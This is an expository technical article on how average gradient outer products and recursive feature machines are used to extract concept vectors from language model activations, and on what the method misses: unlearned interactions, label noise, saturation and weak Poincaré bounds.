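# What average gradient outer products miss when they are used to extract concepts from neural networks

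## How gradient outer products are used to find concepts

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers, called the token's activation at that layer. Researchers have found that many concepts, such as sadness, the Spanish language, and refusal of a request, correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of activations. A direction that represents a concept is called a concept vector. Researchers can use a good concept vector to detect the concept by measuring how far an activation extends along it. They can also steer the model, which means adding the vector to the activations while the model writes to push the output toward the concept.

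The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is a matrix that researchers use to find concept vectors. It measures how strongly a fitted function's output changes, on average over a dataset, when its input moves slightly in each direction. The directions of strongest change serve as the concept vectors. The matrix leaves out much of the information about the function, so any claim about a model that rests on the matrix also depends on what it leaves out.

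### The matrix and a small example

Start with a predictor $f$, a function that takes a vector $x$ with $d$ entries and returns a number. Here $x$ is usually an activation and $f(x)$ an estimate of how strongly some concept is present. A predictor that someone trains separately to read a labeled concept from a network's activations is a probe. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of slopes of $f$ at the point $x$, one for each entry of $x$. Its outer product with itself is a $d \times d$ table in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$th slope times the $j$th slope. The AGOP is the average of these tables over $n$ data points:

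$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

For any direction $v$ of length one, the gradient energy $v^\top G v$ is the mean squared slope of the predictor along $v$, which is the average of $(v \cdot \nabla f(x_i))^2$. An eigenvector of $G$ is a direction that $G$ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch, which equals its gradient energy. The eigenvectors of $G$ are perpendicular to one another, and the top eigenvector is the direction with the most gradient energy. For predictors that return several numbers, such as one score per class, *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) defines the AGOP as the average of $J^\top J$, where the Jacobian $J$ contains one gradient per output.

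Take $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$. Its gradient is $(3, 1)$ at every point, so every data point contributes the same table and the average is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $(3, 1)$ gives $(30, 10)$, so $(3, 1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 10. Scaled to length one, it is about $(0.95, 0.32)$. The matrix sends the perpendicular direction $(-1, 3)$ to zero because a step along it lowers $3x_1$ by exactly as much as it raises $x_2$. The matrix therefore has rank one, with only one direction that has a nonzero eigenvalue.

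The calculation doesn't depend on the numbers 3 and 1. A linear probe $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ has gradient $w$ everywhere, so its AGOP is $ww^\top$ and the top eigenvector is $w$ scaled to length one, which is just the direction of the weights the probe already had. The same is true of logistic regression. Its output is a probability that follows an S-shaped curve, which changes the gradient's length from point to point, but the gradient always lies along $w$. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) therefore uses the normalized weights as the concept vector for linear and logistic probes and computes an AGOP only for its nonlinear probe. A linear predictor with several outputs and weight matrix $W$ has AGOP $W^\top W$, which can have several eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. *Exact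 Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) analyzes repeated fitting and reweighting in that setting.

The AGOP of a single-output probe can add something to ordinary probing only if the gradient's direction varies between data points. Let $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2$, where a third coordinate $x_3$ has no effect, and draw all three coordinates independently from the standard normal distribution. The gradient is $(2x_1, 1, 0)$, so the AGOP is a diagonal matrix with entries 4, 1 and 0. The best linear fit to the same function has weights $(0, 1, 0)$. It misses $x_1$ because $x_1^2$ has no linear correlation with $x_1$. The AGOP's top eigenvector, $(1, 0, 0)$, recovers $x_1$, but a user who keeps only that eigenvector loses $x_2$, which the linear probe would have found.

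### Why the matrix can recover hidden directions

In general, irrelevant directions get no energy, like the third coordinate in that example. Suppose the true function depends only on a few weighted sums of the entries of $x$, so that $f(x) = h(Ux)$. Here $U$ has $r$ perpendicular rows of length one, $r$ is much smaller than $d$, and $h$ is any smooth function of $r$ numbers. Statisticians call this a multi-index model. The rows of $U$ span the central subspace, the smallest set of directions on which $f$ depends.

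By the chain rule, $\nabla f(x) = U^\top \nabla h(Ux)$. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, start from the matrix that follows when one averages over the whole input distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\right] = U^\top\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla h(Ux)\,\nabla h(Ux)^\top\right] U$$

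This is the population AGOP, also called the expected gradient outer product. If $v$ is perpendicular to the central subspace, and so to every row of $U$, then $Uv = 0$ and the energy $v^\top U^\top(\cdots)Uv$ is zero. The eigenvectors with nonzero energy span the central subspace as long as the $r \times r$ matrix in the middle is invertible. It normally is, unless the function does not change along some relevant direction anywhere the inputs fall.

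All of this concerns the true function, but a practitioner has only a fitted predictor and a finite sample. Zhu and colleagues point out that estimating a gradient everywhere in a high-dimensional space is typically no easier than estimating the function itself. But they prove that when the inputs' entries are all $+1$ or $-1$ and the target is a polynomial, the AGOP of a fitted kernel regression can recover the central subspace from far fewer samples than accurate prediction requires. The proof assumes that the low-degree part of the target involves every relevant direction.

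### From average derivatives to recursive feature machines

The idea began in statistics, with models that have a single hidden direction. In 1989 Härdle and Stoker, in *Investigating Smooth Multiple Regression by the Method of Average Derivatives*, showed how to find the weights $\beta$, up to scale, in a model where the mean response is $g(x \cdot \beta)$ and the curve $g$ is unspecified. This works because the gradient of such a function is a multiple of $\beta$ at every $x$, so any weighted average of gradients is also a multiple of $\beta$, as Powell, Stock and Stoker state in *Semiparametric estimation of index coefficients*.

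But averaging the gradients themselves has two drawbacks. Slopes of opposite sign cancel, so the average gradient is zero when $g(t) = t^2$ and the inputs are spread evenly around zero. The average is also a single vector, so it can reveal at most one direction. Averaging outer products avoids both problems, because squares cannot cancel and a sum of rank-one matrices can have any rank. Alexander Samarov studied functionals of this kind in 1993. In 2002 Yingcun Xia and colleagues made the matrix into a practical estimator by fitting a small linear regression around each data point and using its slopes as the gradient. *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a smoothed version of the matrix has an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a broad class of input distributions, with a constant that still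 depends on the dimension.

The AGOP came into use for neural networks through a conjecture. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks learn features by giving more weight to the input directions that most affect their output. Its neural feature ansatz (NFA) is that, for a trained layer with weight matrix $W$, the matrix $W^\top W$ is proportional to the network's AGOP with respect to the layer's input. $W^\top W$ describes how much the layer amplifies each direction of that input. Later versions of the ansatz allow a power of the AGOP, such as its square root. Across 121 classification tasks on tabular data, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. The proofs cover only special cases, such as training on a single example from zero initial weights. Other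 researchers have since found counterexamples, and *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) derives a replacement from first principles. The ansatz is much of the reason researchers tried extracting concept vectors from the AGOP, but the extraction does not need it to be true.

What extraction does need is the algorithm that Radhakrishnan and colleagues built on the same idea, the recursive feature machine (RFM). It gives a kernel predictor the ability to learn which input directions matter. A kernel predictor makes its estimate for a new point from the training points, with more influence for those nearby, and the usual choice here is the Laplace kernel,

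$$K_M(x, z) = e^{-\rho/L}, \qquad \rho^2 = (x-z)^\top M\,(x-z)$$

where $\rho$ is the distance between the two points, $L$ sets how quickly influence fades and the matrix $M$ defines what "nearby" means. At the start $M$ is the identity, which gives ordinary distance. The algorithm fits $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K_M(x_i, x)$ to the labels by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large coefficients. It then computes the AGOP of the fitted $f$ over the training points, puts that matrix (or commonly its square root) in place of $M$, and fits again.

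In the three-coordinate example, the new $M$ has diagonal entries 4, 1 and 0, so the squared distance between two points is four times their squared difference in $x_1$ plus their squared difference in $x_2$. Points that differ only in $x_3$ count as identical, so the next fit cannot depend on noise in that coordinate. A few rounds are usually enough. *xRFM* (2025), which adapts the algorithm to large tables of data, keeps the round that predicts best on validation data. It also describes the procedure as a kind of "supervised" principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which the inputs vary most, whereas the RFM looks for those along which the predicted label varies most.

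Reweighting helps prediction. On the 121 tabular tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 85.4% for the RFM and 83.8% for ridge regression with a fixed Laplace kernel. But reweighting also makes early mistakes harder to undo. The gradient of $K_M(x, z)$ with respect to $x$ is always $M$ times some vector, so the gradients in each round stay within the directions that had energy in the round before. Once a direction's energy reaches zero, it stays there. Energies on real data rarely reach exactly zero, but if the first fit gives a direction too little energy, that direction is already shrunken when the second fit begins. For a linear probe with one output, the direction is fixed after the first fit, because the first AGOP is $ww^\top$ and every later weight vector is a multiple of $w$.

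### Extracting a concept vector from a language model

UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* announced a procedure by Daniel Beaglehole, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues that applies the RFM to the activations of language models. The procedure starts with labeled prompts. For example, to separate Isaac Newton the physicist from Cam Newton the football player, the team took sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles, preceded each with a question asking whether the fact was about Isaac Newton, and labeled each prompt 1 or 0 depending on which article its sentence came from. Davarmanesh and colleagues follow another design, in which the prompts are 400 general statements and half of them have a prefix that evokes the concept, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage.

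The researchers run each prompt through the model and record one activation per layer, by convention at the last token or one near it, because a late token's activation can draw on everything before it. They then train a separate RFM for each layer to predict the labels from these activations. Beaglehole's team ran eight rounds per layer and used held-out prompts to choose the kernel's width and the ridge penalty. The top eigenvector of the final AGOP becomes that layer's concept vector. Its sign is arbitrary, because $v$ and $-v$ have the same energy, so the researchers pick the sign that makes the activations' projections onto the vector correlate positively with the labels.

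An AGOP built from 400 prompts is a sum of 400 rank-one matrices, so at most 400 directions can have any energy. Activations in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which both groups studied, have 4,096 entries, so most directions get no energy, regardless of their role in the model.

To detect a concept, Beaglehole's team projected new activations at every layer onto the top one to six eigenvectors, depending on the task, and trained a second small predictor to combine the projections into one prediction. These detectors often did better than a language model asked to judge the text. To steer a model, the team multiplied each layer's concept vector by a coefficient and added it to that layer's activations as the model generated text. With the Isaac Newton vectors added, a Llama model asked to list Cam Newton's accomplishments described him as an English mathematician who wrote the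 *Principia*. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to models that compose music, and the steered music followed its text prompts almost as closely as unsteered music did.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from the AGOP. Davarmanesh and colleagues steered the same Llama model toward 512 concepts and had another language model judge whether its answers fit the concept. They counted the best result over a range of coefficients. They varied the method and the token that supplied the activations. All four candidate tokens belong to the fixed formatting between the prompt and the model's answer.

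| Method | Lowest score over the four tokens | Highest score over the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 26.6% | 61.3% |
| Logistic regression | 26.8% | 55.1% |
| Difference of class means | 24.3% | 49.4% |
| Linear regression | 27.3% | 40.2% |

The RFM has the best top score, so the nonlinear probe seems to help. But moving to a different formatting token changed its score by about 35 percentage points, while its lead over logistic regression at any one token was never more than about 6. For fears, the gap between tokens was even wider. The marker that opens the header of the assistant's turn gave about 75%, and the marker that closes it gave about 10%. Choosing the token separately at each layer, according to how much weight the model's attention mechanism placed on the concept prefix, and using that weight as a graded label instead of 0 or 1 together brought the RFM to about 95%. The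 choice of activations and labels can therefore decide whether a concept looks steerable, even before anyone computes a gradient.

### The gradient of a probe and the gradient of the network

The extraction procedure uses the language model only to supply activations. The gradients are those of the probe, and no derivative passes through the model's later layers. A high-energy direction in a probe's AGOP is one along which the probe's estimate of the concept changes quickly.

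The neural feature ansatz uses a different AGOP, because its predictor is the network itself. This AGOP is computed from the gradient of the network's output, or of its loss (the measure of error that training reduces), with respect to the activations at some layer. A high-energy direction is then one along which small changes alter what the network does. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this version on an image classifier that detected lipstick in photographs of faces with about 91% accuracy. Most of the AGOP's energy was at the eyes. They checked this by editing the test images. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2.

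The two matrices have the same size when computed at the same layer, but they are not interchangeable, because their top eigenvectors can be perpendicular. This happens, for example, when two entries of an activation both carry a concept, and a probe depends on one entry while the network's later layers depend on the other.

### Where information can drop out

Each step from a network's activations to the claim that a direction represents a concept can lose or distort information. The predictor has to fit the data, and if it has not learned an interaction between two features, its gradients will not contain that interaction. Gradients describe the predictor's behavior only very near each data point, so an input can look irrelevant when the output is merely saturated. Taking the outer product of each gradient with itself removes the gradient's overall sign and can give quite different functions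 the same matrix. Averaging then dilutes directions that matter only in some regions, and the result depends on the choice of inputs and the scale of the activations. The matrix's eigenvectors are always perpendicular, but a network may store more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Finally, a direction's success at predicting a concept does not show whether the model uses that direction, or how well a monitor built on it will perform on new kinds of text.

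## Interactions that the fitted predictor has not learned

Some directions affect a function only in combination with others. Suppose an input is drawn uniformly from the Boolean hypercube, so each entry is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The function $f(x) = x_1x_2$ equals +1 when the two entries agree and −1 when they differ. Knowing either entry alone doesn't help predict $f$, so a linear probe with plenty of data gives both a weight near zero. The parity function extends this to $k$ entries. It is the sign of their product, which on the hypercube equals the product, and knowing only $k-1$ of the entries doesn't help predict it.

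The population AGOP, which uses the gradients of the true function, has energy along every relevant direction in such cases. The gradient of $x_1x_2$ is $(x_2, x_1, 0, \dots, 0)$. Its first two entries always square to 1 and their product averages to zero, so the matrix has ones in its first two diagonal positions and zeros everywhere else. For a parity, the slope along each relevant entry is the product of the other $k-1$ relevant entries, which also always squares to 1, so all $k$ directions have a gradient energy of 1. The matrix shows that these directions matter, but not how they combine. If a researcher's AGOP has no energy along them, the cause is the fitted predictor.

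### What a kernel predictor learns first

Any function on the hypercube is a weighted sum of products of distinct entries, and the degree of a product is the number of entries in it. With 100 entries there are 100 products of degree one, 4,950 of degree two and 161,700 of degree three. With $d$ entries, the number of products of degree $p$ grows like $d^p$. A kernel predictor that starts from ordinary distance treats all products of the same degree alike and has to estimate all their weights at once, so it learns one degree after another as the amount of data grows.

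Kernel ridge regression is the fit that an RFM performs in each round. Given $n = d^{p+\delta}$ samples, where $p$ is a whole number and $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, it learns the part of the target with degree $p$ or less, $f_{\le p}$, and almost nothing of the rest. Earlier researchers had proved this for the predictor's values. In May 2026 Zhu and colleagues proved a counterpart for its gradients. If $\hat M$ is the AGOP of the fitted predictor, then as $d$ grows

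$$\left\|\hat M - \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f_{\le p}(x)\,\nabla f_{\le p}(x)^\top\right]\right\|_{\mathrm{op}} \to 0$$

The left side is the largest error in gradient energy along any unit direction. The AGOP therefore approaches the AGOP of the target's low-degree part, which may differ from the AGOP of the full target. If the low-degree part varies along every relevant direction, the top eigenvectors recover the central subspace. A direction that appears only in higher-degree products gets almost no gradient energy.

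The proof assumes that the inputs are uniform on the hypercube, the label noise is Gaussian, and the target is a polynomial whose degree and number of hidden directions stay fixed as $d$ grows. The kernel must be a smooth function of the inner product of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel meets this condition on the hypercube, but the Laplace kernel, the usual choice for RFMs, does not, because it has a kink where the two inputs coincide. The hidden directions must also spread over many entries, which rules out a target that depends on only a few entries.

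That last condition excludes $f(x) = x_1 + x_2x_3x_4$, the simplest example of a missed interaction. In *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025) had already proved a similar theorem that covers such targets, and also covers the Laplace kernel. Their theorem is about the diagonal of the AGOP, which holds the energy of each entry. All four entries have an energy of 1 in the true function. With $d = 100$, the theorem suggests the following energies for the fitted predictor.

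| Samples | Energy of $x_1$ | Energy of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ($d^{1.5}$) | near 1 | near 0 |
| 32,000 ($d^{2.25}$) | near 1 | near 0 |
| 316,000 ($d^{2.75}$) | near 1 | about 0.1 times a constant |
| well over 1,000,000 ($d^3$) | near 1 | near 1 |

The faint signal in the third row comes from a correction term. Once $\delta$ passes one half, the products of degree $p+1$ begin to appear in the gradients, with their energy reduced by a factor proportional to $d^{-2(1-\delta)}$. So $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ begin to appear at around $d^{2.5}$, or 100,000 samples, and reach their full energy only beyond $d^3$. The theorem is asymptotic and leaves its constants unspecified, so these numbers illustrate how the requirement grows but don't predict what would happen at exactly $d = 100$.

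In this example, the predictor's poor accuracy would suggest that it has missed something, since the product accounts for half of the target's variance. The omission is harder to notice when the interaction is weaker. For $x_1 + 0.3\,x_2x_3x_4$, a predictor that has learned only $x_1$ explains about 92% of the variance, but its AGOP still misses three of the four relevant directions.

### Finding the directions before predicting well

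The same theorems explain how an AGOP can reveal the right directions before the predictor is accurate. A direction becomes visible if it appears in just one low-degree term, even when most of its effect comes through terms the predictor has not learned.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with $d = 100$ and a target that depends on a single hidden direction $u$. With $z = u \cdot x$, the target was

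$$h(z) = z + \frac{z^4 - 6z^2 + 3}{\sqrt{24}}$$

The two terms contribute equally to the variance when $z$ is normally distributed. Kernel regression would need on the order of $d^4$ samples, or 100 million, to learn the second term, but the gradient of the first already points along $u$. As the sample grew, the angle between the AGOP's top eigenvector and $u$ became small while the prediction error was still large. After finding $u$, a researcher can project the data onto it and fit the rest of the function in one dimension, which takes far less data. The experiments also included hidden directions with only about four nonzero entries each. These directions violate the theorem's spreading condition, and the results suggest that recovery doesn't depend on that condition.

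In 2025, Zhu and colleagues also tested a starker case, $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2x_3$ with $d = 200$. A single kernel fit on $d^{0.6}$ samples, only about 24, gave the three relevant entries visibly more energy than the others. Predictions were still poor with $d^2$ samples, or 40,000.

### When low-order terms lead to higher-order ones

Reweighting can let later fits learn interactions that the first fit misses, provided the target also contains simpler terms that reveal their variables step by step. When the target is $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, for example, the first fit finds $x_1$ because it appears alone in a term. Reweighting then stretches the data along $x_1$, which moves points with different values of $x_1$ far apart, so the next fit can treat them almost as separate datasets. Within each of these, $x_1$ is constant and $x_1x_2$ is linear in $x_2$, so the second fit finds $x_2$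 as easily as it would from a linear term. A later fit finds $x_3$ in the same way.

Zhu and colleagues analyzed the iteratively reweighted kernel machine, a relative of the RFM that uses only the diagonal of the AGOP. They measured the difficulty of a target by its leap complexity. This is the largest number of new entries that any step introduces when the target's products are added one at a time, in the order that keeps this number as small as possible. It is 1 for $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, 3 for $x_1 + x_2x_3x_4$, and $k$ for a parity of $k$ entries. On the hypercube, a target with leap complexity $k$ and few relevant entries takes just over $d^{k-1/2}$ samples per round and a fixed number of rounds.

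In an experiment with $d = 500$ and the target $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$, the first fit found only $x_1$ and $x_2$. Within ten rounds, each with about 270 samples, the algorithm also found $x_3$ and $x_4$. The algorithm would help much less with $x_1 + x_2x_3x_4$, because knowing $x_1$ doesn't make the product any easier to find. Finding it still takes about $d^{2.5}$ samples.

The algorithm also differs from the RFMs used for concept extraction. It draws fresh samples in every round and adds a small constant, called a safeguard, to every weight so that an entry judged irrelevant in one round can recover in the next. Zhu and colleagues call both steps essential, for their proofs and for their experiments on hierarchical targets. The concept-extraction RFM that Davarmanesh and colleagues describe includes neither step. The problem is also harder when the relevant directions are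 rotated away from the individual entries. A full-matrix version of the algorithm learned a rotated form of the same target, but it needed more samples and about 40 rounds instead of 10, while Beaglehole's team stopped after eight rounds.

### Experiments with parities

A parity has no low-order terms at all, so there is nothing for reweighting to build on. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* includes tests of RFMs on this problem, with inputs of 50 entries and labels that give the sign of the product of $k$ of them. After five rounds with a Gaussian kernel, the RFM's matrix was concentrated on the correct entries in each of these settings:

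| Entries in the parity ($k$) | Samples | Possible sets of $k$ entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1,225 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 19,600 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 230,300 |

These sample sizes worked, but smaller ones might have worked too. All of them are well below $d^k$, which is about 6 million for $k = 4$, so the asymptotic thresholds can overestimate the data needed at moderate dimensions. Even so, the experiments used ten times as much data for each additional entry. With 25,000 samples and $k = 4$, a variant of the RFM that uses the paper's own matrix in place of the AGOP went through a phase transition, improving suddenly, as neural networks do when they learn parities. Directions extracted before such a jump would probably show no trace of the interaction.

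### Wrong labels

The fit can also fail when there is enough data but some of it is wrong. Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, trained RFMs on arithmetic with remainders. In the addition task, the input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 60, and the label is the remainder when their sum is divided by 61. This is a pure interaction, because knowing only one of the numbers does not help predict the answer. RFMs trained on half of all possible pairs, with correct labels, can answer the other half perfectly.

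Pasternak then corrupted between 2% and 32% of the training labels. The neural networks' test accuracy stayed above 80%, but the RFM's fell steeply, and at 32% noise the gap was 68 percentage points. To find the cause, Pasternak trained an ordinary kernel predictor on features from the first layer of a neural network. With features learned at 16% noise, the kernel predictor was almost perfect at every noise level. It had an advantage at higher noise levels because its features came from cleaner data, but it also beat the RFM by a wide margin when it used features from a network trained at 32% noise.

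Pasternak concludes that label noise mainly corrupts the AGOP and that kernel regression can tolerate it. But the two are hard to separate in an RFM, because the first AGOP comes from a predictor fitted to the noisy labels using ordinary distance, and its gradients carry the noise into every later round. The RFM could also fail with correct labels. When Pasternak randomly sampled the training pairs with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, the RFM still fitted its training data perfectly but did much worse on new pairs. A modified algorithm that transforms the labels, uses a stronger ridge penalty and averages the AGOP over several rounds closed about 64% of the performance gap caused by label noise.

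### From the hypercube to a few hundred prompts

Concept extraction usually works with much smaller samples, such as the 400 prompts used by Davarmanesh and colleagues. UC San Diego reports that Belkin's team needed fewer than 500. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of that team's work, used as few as 64, although some of its detection benchmarks supplied thousands. An activation with $d = 4{,}096$ entries has about 8.4 million pairs of entries. In the theorems' terms, 400 prompts are about $d^{0.72}$ and 64 are exactly $d^{0.5}$. If activations behaved like random points on the hypercube, the effects of single entries would be barely detectable at these sample sizes, and detecting interactions would take far more prompts.

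Activations differ from these inputs, mostly in ways that make the problem easier. Their entries are correlated, so a set of prompts may vary mainly along a few dozen directions. If there were 20 such directions, there would be only 190 pairs to distinguish, and 400 prompts might be enough. Activations are also not evenly balanced around zero. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each +1 with probability 0.8, then $x_1x_2$ is no longer a pure interaction, because the best linear fit gives each entry a weight of 0.6. A network may also have computed the interaction in an earlier layer and stored the result along a separate direction, where a linear probe can find it. There is some evidence that the theory's predictions hold outside the hypercube. The reweighting experiments of Zhu and colleagues gave similar results with Gaussian inputs, and their algorithms performed about as well as neural networks on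 pixels from real photographs, although the labels were still artificial.

It is unclear whether the RFMs used in concept extraction learn interactions. On four hallucination benchmarks, Beaglehole and colleagues compared probes that each used the single best layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The RFM's accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below that of linear regression to 3.4 points above it. Such small differences could mean that the activations contain few useful interactions, or that the RFM failed to find them. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could choose two directions in the same activations, label each prompt by whether its activation is either above average along both or below average along both, and check whether the usual procedure recovers the two directions.

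Collecting more prompts doesn't necessarily help. When Davarmanesh and colleagues tripled their dataset to 1,200 prompts, steering got worse with labels of 0 and 1 but improved with graded labels based on attention. They suggest that a prefix evokes the concept more strongly in some prompts than in others, whereas with labels of 0 and 1 every prefixed prompt gets a 1. If so, some of those labels are close to wrong, and Pasternak's results suggest that RFMs are especially sensitive to wrong labels when the target is an interaction.

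## Saturated outputs, flat regions and small rapid variation

The AGOP can be misleading even when the predictor has learned the right function. A gradient measures the effect of an infinitely small change, but people usually call an input important when a change of realistic size has a large effect. An output can be flat around every data point yet differ greatly between points, or it can rise and fall steeply while staying within a narrow range.

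Take $f(x) = \sigma(10x_1) + 0.1x_2$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Flipping $x_1$ changes the output by almost exactly 1, and flipping $x_2$ changes it by 0.2, so $x_1$ accounts for about 96% of the output's variance. But at both values of $x_1$ the sigmoid has leveled off, or saturated. The squared slope along $x_1$ is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with 0.01 along $x_2$, so the AGOP's top eigenvector points almost entirely along $x_2$.

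If $k$ replaces the 10 in this function, the gradient energy of $x_1$ falls as its effect grows:

| Steepness $k$ | Change in output when $x_1$ flips | Gradient energy of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.0000002 |

Saturation would do no harm if it shrank every slope by the same factor, because multiplying a matrix by a constant leaves its eigenvectors unchanged. The ranking is wrong here because the output saturates in $x_1$ but not in $x_2$.

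The opposite failure occurs with $f(x) = x_1 + 0.1\sin(50x_2)$ and standard Gaussian inputs. The second term oscillates rapidly but shifts the output by at most 0.1 in either direction. Its slope, $5\cos(50x_2)$, has a mean square of 12.5, while the slope along $x_1$ is always 1. The top eigenvector therefore points along $x_2$, which accounts for only about 0.5% of the output's variance.

### What small and large eigenvalues can prove

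The two failures are not equally hard to rule out. For a standard Gaussian input and any smooth function $h$, the Poincaré inequality states that

$$\mathrm{Var}(h(x)) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla h(x)\|^2\right]$$

In other words, a function cannot vary much over the distribution unless it has a slope somewhere that inputs actually fall. Engineers use this fact to simplify models with many inputs. They compute the population AGOP, keep the top $r$ eigenvectors, and call the space that these span the active subspace. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, proved a bound on the resulting error. If $F$ is the best approximation of $f$ that uses only the position within the active subspace, and $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the eigenvalues, then

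$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - F(x))^2\right] \le C\,(\lambda_{r+1} + \dots + \lambda_d)$$

The Poincaré constant $C$ depends on the distribution of the inputs and equals 1 for a standard Gaussian. The discarded directions therefore account for little of the variance when their eigenvalues are small.

Large eigenvalues are much weaker evidence, because the inequality only bounds the error from above. Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018) point out in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions* that a function may depend on very few directions even when its eigenvalues shrink slowly. They also construct sums of sine waves for which the method chooses the worst possible directions. If three waves have amplitudes 1, 0.5 and 0.25, their recipe gives them frequencies 1, 4 and 16. The waves' variances are about 0.43, 0.13 and 0.03, but their gradient energies are about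 0.57, 2 and 8, so the gradient energies rank the waves in reverse order. For linear functions, by contrast, the bound equals the true error, and for quadratic functions without linear terms the method still picks the best directions.

The same inequality connects the AGOP to Sobol indices, a standard measure of importance in the analysis of computer models. The total Sobol index of an input is the share of the output's variance that remains unexplained when all the other inputs are known, so it counts interactions as well as the input's separate effect. For independent inputs it satisfies

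$$T_i \le \frac{C_i\,G_{ii}}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

where $G_{ii}$ is the gradient energy of input $i$ and $C_i$ is the Poincaré constant of that input's distribution. In the ripple example, the bound for $x_1$ is 0.995, which is exactly its index. The bound for $x_2$ is 12.4 and its index is 0.005. Since no share can exceed 1, a bound of 12.4 conveys nothing.

Sobol indices take many evaluations to estimate, so analysts use the derivative bound, which takes fewer, to screen out unimportant inputs, as *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) explains. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended the bound from uniform and normal inputs to a much wider class of distributions. In practice the rankings often agree. Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, gave each input an activity score, the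 sum of its squared entries in the leading eigenvectors, weighted by the eigenvalues. The scores ranked inputs consistently with the standard measures in the science and engineering models they tested. Complete reversals like the one in the sine example are probably rare in models whose outputs vary slowly, and Zahm and colleagues advise against using the derivative bound for other models.

### Why separated clusters weaken the guarantee

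In the saturated example, $x_1$ has almost no gradient energy but accounts for most of the variance. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because no finite Poincaré constant exists when inputs take only the values +1 and −1. A function can be flat at both inputs and still have a different output at each.

Real activations are spread out, but those from prompts with and without a concept often form two separate groups. Suppose that, along one direction, the data are an equal mixture of two normal distributions centered at −4 and +4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A function that is 0 up to −1, rises linearly to 1 at +1, and stays there has a variance of about 0.25. Only 0.13% of the data fall on the slope, so the function's gradient energy is about 0.0003, and the Poincaré constant must be at least 740. With centers at −6 and +6, it must be at least 3.5 million. Single Gaussians with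 the same variances as these two mixtures have constants of 17 and 37.

A good concept detector also behaves like this function, returning 0 for one group, 1 for the other, and rarely anything in between. In a sample of 400 points with centers at −4 and +4, it is more likely than not that no point falls on the slope. If none does, the AGOP is exactly zero, although the function separates the groups almost perfectly. Constantine and colleagues warned of a similar problem with step functions in high dimensions, where sampled gradients may miss the true directions of variation.

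The Poincaré inequality can also fail for single-peaked distributions. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) notes that heavy-tailed distributions may not satisfy an ordinary Poincaré inequality. *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* (Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth, 2019) derives error bounds for cases where the Poincaré constant is unbounded, but they shrink more slowly with the discarded eigenvalues than the usual bounds do.

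### Flat regions in language models

If a language model's own output is flat around the activations it normally produces, saturation would affect an AGOP computed from the model's gradients. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested for this flatness in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They recorded the activations $A$ and $B$ at the last token of two prompts, after the model's first layer. They then reran the first prompt with $A + \alpha(B - A)$ in place of $A$, for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved. The main test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, and OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

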